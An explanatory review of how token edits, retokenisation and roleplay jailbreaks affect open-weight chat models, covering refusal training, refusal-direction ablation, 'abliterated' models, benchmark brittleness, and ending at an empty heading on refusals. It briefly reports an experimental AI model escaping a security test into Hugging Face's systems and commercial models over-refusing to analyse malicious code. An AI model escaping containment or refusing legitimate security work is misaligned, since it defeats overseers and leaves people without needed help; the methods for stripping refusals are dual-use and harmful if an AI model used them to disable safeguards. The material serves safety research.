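# Robustness of Open-Weight Language Models to Token Edits and Roleplay Jailbreaks

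## Background: open-weight chat models, tokens and refusals

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model learns in training and that determine how it turns input text into output text. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM are well-known families. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send text to them over the internet. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (2026), calls the common label "open source" an imprecise shorthand for open-weight models, since their developers seldom release the training data or code.

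After its initial training, a language model only continues text. Most people use open-weight models in instruction-tuned form, which means they have been trained further to follow requests and to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. Token edits insert, substitute or delete small pieces of the prompt, while roleplay jailbreaks give the model a character to play or present the request as part of a fictional story. Both change the prompt but not the model's weights.

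Robustness matters more as open-weight models become more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

### From a message to a sequence of tokens

A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and passes the language model a list of their numbers rather than the letters. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, so a common word tends to have its own token, while a rare name or a misspelling is split into several.

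Take the sentence "The library opens at nine." The splits below are illustrative, since each model family has its own tokeniser.

| Edit | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | The library opens at nine. | The / library / opens / at / nine / . |
| Insertion | The library usually opens at nine. | The / library / usually / opens / at / nine / . |
| Substitution | The library opens at ten. | The / library / opens / at / ten / . |
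| Deletion | The library opens nine. | The / library / opens / nine / . |
| One-letter typo | The libxary opens at nine. | The / lib / x / ary / opens / at / nine / . |

The typo changes one character and barely slows a human reader, but it replaces the token "library" with three fragments and moves every later token two positions along. A limit of one changed character therefore allows a different set of prompts than a limit of one changed token, which matters when two studies both describe their edits as "small". The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much it changes the meaning. Swapping "nine" for "ten" is a minimal token edit but makes the sentence false, while the typo is a larger edit that preserves the meaning.

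The same text can also be split into tokens in more than one way. A tokeniser normally produces one standard split, but someone who runs the model directly can feed it "lib" and "rary" as two tokens instead of the single token "library". Retokenisation covers both splits that change because the text was edited and splits that someone chooses for unchanged text.

The *Transformers documentation* from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, describes how software formats a conversation for a chat model. The software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, or "system" for directions on how the model should act. A chat template then joins the messages into one sequence, with control tokens to mark where each turn starts and stops. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts a pair of markers around each user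 message, whereas Zephyr-7B's template labels each speaker. According to the documentation, chat models perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens.

An older Hugging Face guide, *Templates for Chat Models*, shows how a chat template formats a conversation for Llama-2-7B-chat. The template turns three messages into a single string, in which only the control tokens separate the user's words from the model's. The sample code also contains a line that switches off a default system prompt. Two testers who type the same words can therefore send the model different token sequences without noticing.

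The system prompt, the text placed ahead of the conversation to set a role or rules, can change how well a jailbreak works even when it is not an attack itself. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept a set of finished jailbreaks fixed and changed only an ordinary personality description in the system prompt. For one attack on Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded went from 2% to 58%. With the same descriptions but no jailbreak, no harmful requests succeeded on any of the seven models.

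### Keeping an answer and keeping a refusal

Task robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when the prompt is untidy. If a library opens at nine, the model should still say so when the user misspells "library". The edits in such a test imitate what people do when they type fast, paraphrase or lay out a question differently. Earlier studies that Park and colleagues cite found that paraphrase and formatting alone can shift a model's scores. Because nobody is trying to make the model fail, an average over typical edits is a sensible summary.

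Refusal robustness is how well a model keeps refusing a harmful request when someone edits or reframes it to get an answer. An attacker can discard every attempt that fails. A model might refuse 99 variants of a request but answer the hundredth, which the attacker can then use and share. Average results over random typos are therefore weak evidence of refusal robustness.

The two can differ, though people often conflate them, partly because the same edits are used to test both. If an edit garbles a harmful request so badly that the model no longer recognizes its subject, the refusal may disappear, but so may any useful answer. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a mild case of this, in which publicly known jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in the model's responses in both cybersecurity and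 biology. Whether such a reply counts as a broken refusal depends on who or what is judging it.

A model can score perfectly on refusal robustness by refusing everything, so tests of refusal also need to measure over-refusal, or how often the model refuses harmless requests. Over-refusal has caused problems in practice. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hall, Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

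### How a model learns to refuse

Developers teach models to refuse in much the same way they teach them to be helpful, with examples and feedback. Typically, they first train the model on conversations in which a harmful request gets a polite refusal, so that such replies become more probable. Then people, or another model, compare candidate replies to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the preferred kind, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and a useful answer if it is harmless. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes "legions of workers" who instruct the large companies' models in this way.

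Refusal training teaches a model a tendency to refuse from a finite set of examples, rather than giving it a list of forbidden topics to check before it replies. The model has to extend this tendency to requests unlike any of the examples, and it does so imperfectly, answering some harmful requests and refusing some innocent ones. Park and colleagues suggest that refusal training may not generalise evenly across the contexts in which people use a model, so that even a modest change of context moves the model away from the conditions under which it learned to refuse. They offer this as one possible explanation and do not test it directly, but it would account for much of what both token edits and roleplay appear to do.

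### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) provides some of the clearest evidence of how refusal training changes a model. The models studied are now old, but the method is still in everyday use.

As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer of the network takes this list as input and adds to its values. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so researchers can test whether the points for prompts the model refuses differ consistently from the points for other prompts.

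To find out, the researchers run a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones through the model. They record the activation *h* at one layer and one position, among the template tokens that follow the user's message, where the model is about to begin its reply. They average over each set and subtract:

*r* = mean of *h* over harmful prompts − mean of *h* over harmless prompts

Each layer and position yields a candidate, and the researchers select among them by testing which one affects refusal most when they remove it. Write *r̂* for the chosen vector scaled to length one. Removing the direction, which researchers call ablation, means subtracting from every activation whatever part of it lies along *r̂*:

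*h′* = *h* − (*r̂* · *h*) *r̂*

Adding it means pushing the activation the other way, by an amount α:

*h′* = *h* + α *r̂*

For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and average (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then *r* is (2, 0) and *r̂* is (1, 0). If a new prompt's activation is (2.8, 0.4), removing the component along *r̂* leaves (0, 0.4). The second number is unchanged, so the activation keeps any other information it held about the prompt.

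Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, with little loss of general ability, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The result is persuasive because both interventions worked, and a by-product of refusal would not be expected to switch refusal on and off.

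The meaning of the direction is less certain. The averages compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the difference could represent the harmfulness of a prompt as easily as the decision to refuse it, and Arditi and colleagues do not claim to know which. Later researchers have varied the comparison. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, which comes closer to isolating refusal.

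The claim that a single direction controls refusal also needs qualifying. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 groups of prompts. Some groups contained harmful requests, while others called for refusal for different reasons, such as a request being incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B the directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical, 0 unrelated). Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the safety direction was more selective. It nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups. One direction is therefore still an effective way to control refusals of harmful requests, although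 it poorly describes how models represent refusal internally.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Removing the refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four, but refusal did not separate as cleanly from general ability as it had in earlier chat models. If the finding in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) holds up, the same refusal direction applies across safety-aligned languages.

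The direction is useful for studying prompts because someone with the weights can measure how far an edit or a role moves the activations along it. Park and colleagues found that the activations' position along the direction strongly predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed.

### What open weights change

A company that serves a closed model can screen requests with a separate classifier, watch for suspicious accounts, and patch a weakness the day after someone publishes it. Almost none of these protections come with a downloaded model. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Anyone running a private copy can leave out the other protections, and the developer cannot see what that person asks. The developer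 also cannot take the model back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, makes this point central to its case for new safeguards.

Downloadable weights mostly make testing easier. A hosted model may change without notice, and hidden filters may cause some of its refusals. With downloaded weights, an outside tester can fix the model version, template, system prompt and randomness of the output, then repeat the test later. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it ran the weights on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings and stated which reduced-precision version it used. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check that the model was configured correctly. CAISI added no outside filters, because a self-hosted copy would have none. The closed American models in the safeguard tests kept their filters, so those tests compare a model on its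 own with complete products.

Users can also edit the weights, which limits what any prompt-based test can establish. Instead of removing the refusal direction from the activations on every run, a user can alter the weights so that the network no longer writes anything along that direction. Hobbyists call the result an "abliterated" model. Michigan Public reported that by May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of these models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that new tools had made the process quick enough for people with no expertise. Another way to change the weights is to train the model further on harmful examples. OpenAI did this itself before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company considered the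 results in deciding to release the models.

A model's resistance to clever prompts therefore doesn't limit what a determined user can get out of it, so CAISI treats its prompt-only results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The results are still useful because many people use open-weight models through someone else's product, such as a customer-service assistant, where they can enter prompts but can't change the weights. Refusal robustness is a real barrier for them and for casual users who never look for an altered copy.

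### Where the two kinds of attack came from

Research on adversarial text edits began with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. HotFlip, which Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2017, used a model's gradients (how its error changes as its input changes) to estimate which single-character swap would increase the error most. A few swaps were often enough to change the label. In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues used a similar search to find short strings of tokens that caused errors when attached to almost any input. Both attacks targeted task robustness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues instead applied gradient search to chat models, optimising a suffix, often gibberish to a human reader, that made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. They needed open weights to compute the gradients, but some of the suffixes also worked on closed models.

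Roleplay jailbreaks began with users. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, people were sharing prompts that asked it to play a character without restrictions. The best known was called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". These prompts are readable prose, and writing one requires no mathematics or access to the model's weights. In 2023, researchers began using fictions nested inside other fictions and programs that generate personas automatically. AutoDAN, one of the attacks in Park and colleagues' experiments, combines the two approaches by starting from prompts that people wrote and improving them through automated search.

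## How token edits affect ordinary tasks

Researchers test task robustness by damaging a prompt according to a fixed rule and comparing the model's output before and after. The rule matters as much as the result, because "5% noise" can mean that one word in twenty is altered in one study and almost a quarter of all words in another.

### The edits defined

Suppose a prompt has *N* tokens, and let *p* be the rate of editing, a number between 0 and 1. The common rules are these:

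| Edit | Rule | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Token substitution | Replace each token, with probability *p*, by a random token from the vocabulary | Tokens |
| Word substitution | Replace each word, with probability *p*, by a random word from the vocabulary | Words |
| Synonym replacement | Swap selected words for synonyms from a thesaurus | Words |
| Word deletion | Remove each word with probability *p* | Words |
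| Character substitution | Replace each character, with probability *p*, by a random character | Characters |
| Keyboard typo | Replace selected characters by a neighbouring key | Characters |
| Space insertion | After each character, with probability *p*, add a run of spaces | Characters |
| Window shuffle | Pick a stretch of about *pN* consecutive tokens and put them in random order | Tokens |

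The rules for substitution, typos and shuffling follow *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Word deletion follows *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), and space insertion follows *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026).

The last column of the table matters because the same edit rate damages far more words when it applies to letters than when it applies to whole words. An English word has about five letters, so if each letter changes with probability *p*, the chance that a word has at least one change is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. This is 23% at a rate of 5% and 83% at a rate of 30%, whereas replacing 5% of words damages only 5% of them. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the number of typos as a share of the number of words, so its 10%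 is closer to a 2% rate per character.

The kind of typo can also affect a model's score, even at the same typo rate. Zhao and colleagues built a generator that imitates human typing errors. It places more typos in long words, draws wrong letters from neighbouring keys, and swaps two letters only when different hands would type them. They compared it with a generator that makes the same four kinds of error (replacement, insertion, deletion and transposition) without regard to the keyboard. At a typo rate of 70%, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model scored 38.8 on a set of school maths problems with the realistic typos and 12.0 with the arbitrary ones. They suggest this is because the model's training text contained human typos.

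Researchers also have to decide which part of the prompt to edit. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) puts typos only in the text of the problem and leaves the system prompt, control tokens and answer-format instructions unchanged. In coding tasks, it edits only the docstring, the plain-language description inside the program. Without this restriction, a score may fall because the edit broke the program rather than because the model misread the question.

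### Why a wrong letter can do more damage than a missing word

Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others alone. A wrong letter breaks a word into several unfamiliar fragments, as with "libxary".

Tao and colleagues compared character substitution with word deletion on five families of tokeniser. They measured token-edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one token sequence into the other. At a rate of 10%, character substitution produced six to ten times as much token-edit distance as word deletion. A single character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, about two or three times the 1.0 to 1.7 changed by deleting a word. Most of the remaining gap presumably arises because a text has several times as many characters as words, so the same rate means several times as many edits.

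If fragmentation is the cause, a model that reads text letter by letter should be affected less. Tao and colleagues tested this on sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained one character-level model and three ordinary ones in the same way. With 10% of characters corrupted, the character-level model kept 70% of its score on clean text, and the others kept 49 to 55%. Missing words affected all four about equally. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, also found that those that store whole words as single tokens tended to be more vulnerable to noise than those that use smaller pieces, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar parts.

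The type of edit also matters, not just the number of tokens it changes. When Tao and colleagues compared edits with the same token-edit distance, a word edit moved the model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit. This makes sense, since a misspelled word keeps most of the letters that deleting it would remove. At the same edit rate, character edits do more damage mainly because they change many more tokens, but an edit to a single important word can still matter more than a single typo.

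The same study includes 18 open-weight language models of up to 72 billion parameters and compares each model's next-token probabilities with and without noise. Under word deletion, the models declined along nearly the same curve, with a spread between models of 2.0%, while under character noise the spread was 4.8%. A result about missing words in one model is therefore a fair guide to other models, but a result about typos is a weaker guide because it depends partly on the tokeniser.

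### What edits do to text prediction

Chan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of edit types. They applied six kinds of edit, at several rates, to 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

They used two measures of behaviour. Output divergence compares the text *y* that the model generates from the clean passage with the text *ŷ* that it generates from the edited one:

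divergence = edit distance between *y* and *ŷ* / length of the longer text

It is 0 when the outputs are identical and approaches 1 as they come to share nothing. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how badly the model predicts a sequence of *T* tokens:

NLL = −(1/*T*) Σ log p(*y*ₜ | all earlier tokens)

Higher values mean worse prediction. On clean text the smallest GPT-2 had an NLL of 3.92, which corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of about 2% on (geometric) average. The results for that model were as follows:

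| Edit | Divergence at 5% | 30% | 50% | NLL at 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character substitution | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Token substitution | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Word substitution | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonym replacement | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
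| Window shuffle | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

At 5%, changing characters altered the output about three times as much as changing whole tokens, as expected from the tokeniser measurements. Synonym substitution and shuffling did the least harm, which is unsurprising because a synonym keeps most of the meaning and shuffling keeps every token.

At higher edit rates, the two measures rank the edits differently. Character substitution causes the most divergence at 50%, but token substitution causes by far the highest NLL, and the NLL for character substitution falls as the rate rises from 30% to 50%. Part of this difference is probably an artefact, because the NLL appears to cover the edited text itself, and random tokens are hard for any model to predict. Even an ideal predictor would have an NLL of about 10.8 on a token drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Scrambled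 letters break into short, common fragments that are each easier to predict. A high NLL may therefore reflect the randomness of the edit as much as the model's difficulty with it.

Output divergence has a different weakness because it treats every change alike. A Wikipedia passage has many reasonable continuations, so a different one isn't necessarily wrong. Conversely, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that a similarity score for a whole summary would hardly register a change to one number, name or conclusion.

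#### Random edits and chosen edits

Chan and colleagues also compared random token substitutions with chosen ones, using a version of HotFlip, a gradient method from 2017. At each randomly picked position, they used the gradient to list the 50 replacement tokens that looked most likely to raise the NLL, tried candidates from the list in the model, and kept the best one if it raised the NLL. For every replacement they kept, they made a control with a random token in the same place, so the two sets of edits match in number and position and differ only in the choice of token.

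The chosen tokens did more damage than random ones in all six models at both rates tested. At 30%, the smallest GPT-2 had an NLL of 11.03 with chosen tokens and 8.52 with random ones, while Qwen2.5-1.5B had 9.80 and 8.61. These gaps are partly expected, because the attack selects tokens by their effect on the NLL. Divergence is better evidence because the attack did not optimise it, and the gaps in divergence were smaller. For GPT-2, divergence was 0.25 with chosen tokens and 0.18 with random ones at 5%, and 0.64 and 0.57 at 30%.

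Much of the attack's strength seems to come from trying candidates rather than from the gradient alone. At 30%, GPT-2's NLL was 11.65 when the attack tried 100 candidates, but only 8.91, not far above the random control, when it used just the gradient's top-ranked candidate. The experiment shows that random edits understate the worst case, but not by how much, because an attacker who could also choose the positions would presumably do better still.

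#### What base models leave out

The GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models that Chan and colleagues used are base models, without instruction tuning. The experiment therefore measures how edits disturb prediction. It can't show whether a chat model would still give the right answer, let alone whether edits to a harmful request would weaken a refusal.

Another reason for caution is that output divergence may count good predictions as failures. For a base model, text full of errors is evidence that more errors will follow, so one that continues a garbled passage with more garbled text may be doing its job well. Research on retokenisation suggests that base models do something close to this.

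### What instruction tuning adds

Retokenisation allows a cleaner test than typos because the text stays the same. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split ordinary prompts into tokens in ways the tokeniser would never produce. The random version repeatedly split tokens into smaller valid ones, while the character version made every letter its own token. Neither kind of input appeared in the models' training.

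Instruction-tuned models coped surprisingly well. The researchers ran three of them on 20 benchmarks and calculated how much of the normal score each kept:

| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some losses were much larger than the averages. On the harder set of ARC science questions, OLMo-2's score fell from 77.0 to 32.4 with single-character tokens, while Qwen-2.5 lost only 2.6 points. Unusual splits sometimes improved accuracy. Llama-3.1's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

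To find out where the tolerance comes from, the researchers compared models at successive stages of training, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning (training on example conversations) to the final chat model. Each model received instructions split into single characters and wrote a free-form reply. The base models produced near-nonsense, such as "haviin gauests at your hoome", and at most 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

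They then fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways to see which part of the training mattered. With the standard recipe, 79% of the words in its replies were on the list. Removing the chat template, so that instruction and reply ran together, lowered this to 7%. Keeping the template but filling it with pieces of continuous text instead of instructions and replies gave 18%. A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout worked about as well as the original template. The model apparently needs to learn that the user's text and its own reply are separate turns, so that it can read the user's text without copying its style.

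Two further tests support this explanation. The base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated an oddly split word 90.8% and 92.0% of the time, so both could read it. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but oddly split, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to chance. Both models seem to mistake strange tokens for spelling errors, but the base model continues in the same style while the tuned model replies normally. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) examines the internal workings of tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and attributes their tolerance to recovering whole words from the separate characters.

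Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning does not make models robust to messy input in general. They tested nine base models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, and their tuned versions, in up to 12 languages. The tuned models scored higher on clean text but lost at least as many points to typos as the base models did. On the school maths problems, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 when the typo rate was 40%.

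The two findings are compatible because an unusual split preserves every letter, while a typo destroys information that training cannot fully restore. The tasks also differed. Zheng and colleagues compared base and tuned models on the fluency of long replies, where a base model's tendency to imitate does the most harm. Zhao and colleagues scored tasks with set answers and put three worked examples in the prompt, which show even a base model what to produce. Instruction tuning thus teaches a model to keep its own writing clean, but there is much less evidence that it helps a model interpret a damaged question.

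Ordinary typing errors in English may do little damage. With typos at 10%, Zhao and colleagues found that the tuned Gemma models lost 11.9% of their average score in Russian but gained 2.0% in English, a gain that is probably noise. Tests that use only English may therefore overstate robustness.

### How far edits move benchmark scores

Brittlebench, which researchers at Meta led, applies edits to the benchmarks that developers use to advertise their models. It sorts them into four groups:

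- Word-level edits are typos, missing stop words (small words such as "of" and "the"), words split or run together, and extra spaces.
- Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question with the help of another language model.

All of these edits should leave the right answer unchanged. The researchers checked this by having a model judge 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level edits, and it found that only five had lost crucial information. Human experts agreed with the judge 94% of the time on a smaller sample. The default settings are harsh, though. The typo tool selects each word with probability one half, which is far above an ordinary typist's error rate.

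The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt, and the points lost to the most damaging edit in each group.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
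| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Each figure is the worst result in its group, so it overstates how much a typical edit hurts performance. Each figure in the word-level column is the worst of six edits, while those in the other columns are the worst of three, so the groups are not quite comparable.

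Word-level edits lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, and larger size and closed weights gave little protection. The differences between models are too small to rank them, since there are only six benchmarks and the uncertainty is wide. For example, the 95% interval for Qwen 3 32B runs from 3.2 to 15.6 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably lowers its scores.

Padding separates the models more clearly. Putting a few quotation marks around the question barely affected the closed models but halved Llama 3.1 8B's score. With worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy with quotation marks was 10.7%, well below chance on questions with four or five options. The scoring program accepts only a letter inside a particular answer tag, so the score probably fell because the model often failed to use that format, rather than because it could no longer answer the questions.

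The effect was larger in tests of code writing. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, word-level edits reduced Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. Romanou and colleagues explain that the models copied the damage into their programs, for example by splitting a variable name in two, so that otherwise sensible code would not run. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* confines typos to the docstring to try to keep such damage out of the code. On maths problems, padding cut Qwen's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama's only from 53.8% to 49.2%, and adding context improved Llama's score by almost 12 points.

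When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering, its average loss from the most damaging word-level edits fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

#### When an edit changes the ranking

Edits affect comparisons more when they hurt some models more than others. Qwen 3 8B outscores the smaller Qwen 3 4B on the clean questions, 78.5% to 75.7%. Putting quotation marks around the questions reverses the order, with the 4B model scoring 68.5% and the 8B model 62.0%.

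Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each edit, and found that a single edit changed the order in 63% of cases. Chance must account for some of these changes, because the figure includes swaps between nearly tied models and each model answered only once under each condition. When prompts contained no worked examples, the rank correlation between the original and new orders (1 means identical) ranged from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for added line breaks. The models at the top and bottom of a ranking may well keep their places after such edits, but a lead of two or three points will often disappear.

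### Separating hard questions from sensitive answers

Brittlebench uses the law of total variance to distinguish questions that are hard for a model from questions it can sometimes solve but answers inconsistently. A drop in average accuracy can't show this difference.

Let *Y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if not. *D* stands for the question (the item), and *P* for the version of the prompt. Then:

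Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

For the first term, take the model's average score on each item across all versions of the prompt, and calculate how much those averages vary from item to item. This is item difficulty. For the second, calculate how much the score on a single item varies between versions, and average over the items. This is prompt sensitivity. The brittleness score is the share of the total that comes from prompt sensitivity:

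Π = prompt sensitivity / (item difficulty + prompt sensitivity)

To score a model on several benchmarks, the researchers add up each component across the benchmarks before dividing.

Here is an invented example with four questions and four versions of each:

| Item | Clean | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Item average | Variance within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
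| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

An item that the model gets right a fraction *m* of the time has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*), so item B's variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The prompt sensitivity is the average of the last column, 0.109. The item difficulty is the variance of the four item averages, 0.137. These add up to 0.246, so Π = 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%. If the model had answered A, B and C correctly in every version and D in none, its clean accuracy would still be 75%, but Π would be zero.

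Prompt sensitivity accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models. The share was lower for the two closed models but still above a quarter.

Π can be high even when edits don't lower average accuracy, because an edit may turn as many wrong answers into right ones as the reverse. Guessing can also raise Π, because a model that picks letters at random will flip between right and wrong from one version to the next, and the formula will count the flips as prompt sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat the prompt component as an upper limit on the effect of the edits themselves.

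Prompt sensitivity accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers suggest that many models are now similarly competent on these tests and differ mainly in robustness. On questions as hard as GPQA's, weaker models could also produce this pattern by guessing. Running the unedited prompt several times, with some randomness in the output, would show how often answers flip without any edit.

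### Edits that a model should not ignore

All the tests so far reward a model for giving the same answer after an edit. That goal is flawed on its own, because a model can score perfectly by ignoring the wording. If an edit changes "the largest" to "the smallest", the answer should change.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited the prompts for 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising job-interview questions. They deleted words in steps, replaced a common noun with obscure jargon, or flipped a single important word, such as "max" to "min". They then ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem. Passing after a flip therefore suggests that the model solved the familiar original problem instead of the edited one.

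The six models were GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Newer models have since replaced them. All six were closed, so the results are not direct evidence about open-weight models.

Deletion had almost no effect. The three models that took this test still passed about 85% of the time after losing a reported 90% of the prompt, compared with around 85 to 92% on the unedited problems. The amount deleted is uncertain, because the study also describes each step as removing 10% of the remaining words, and ten such steps would leave about 35% of the text. Either way, the models can't have worked out the task from the description alone.

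The name of the function the models had to write seems to have made up for the deleted words. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with a neutral word, the pass rate after heavy deletion dropped to 65%. LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, and a descriptive name is often enough to identify one. The apparent robustness to missing words is therefore largely recall of a known problem. A person given the same fragment would probably ask what the task was, but the prompt told the models to return a program.

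Flipping a word in the problem should have changed the program, but 46% of the programs still passed the original tests. The other 54% are hard to interpret, although they are usually summarized as cases where the models reacted to the edit. A program that fails the old tests may solve the new problem or may be wrong, and some would have failed without any edit. The 46% is also uncertain, because another language model chose the words to flip, and Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some of the altered problems may still have been compatible with the original tests. They wrote no new tests for the altered problems, so the study shows how often models fell back on the old solution but not how often they solved the new problem.

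The models more often solved the original problem instead of the edited one when the edit introduced jargon. One problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When the prompt said "phonemes" or "morphemes" instead of "characters", all the models used the standard solution of splitting the string at its spaces. Across all the jargon edits, 56% of programs passed the original tests. The reasoning models returned the original solution 4 percentage points more often than the others, even though their written reasoning often repeated the new term.

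The same paired test would also work on open-weight models such as Llama or Qwen, given new problems that the models could not have memorised and a correct answer for each altered version. It would show whether scores on a benchmark such as Brittlebench drop only slightly because the models understand the damaged questions or because they recognise the originals.

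## How token edits affect refusals

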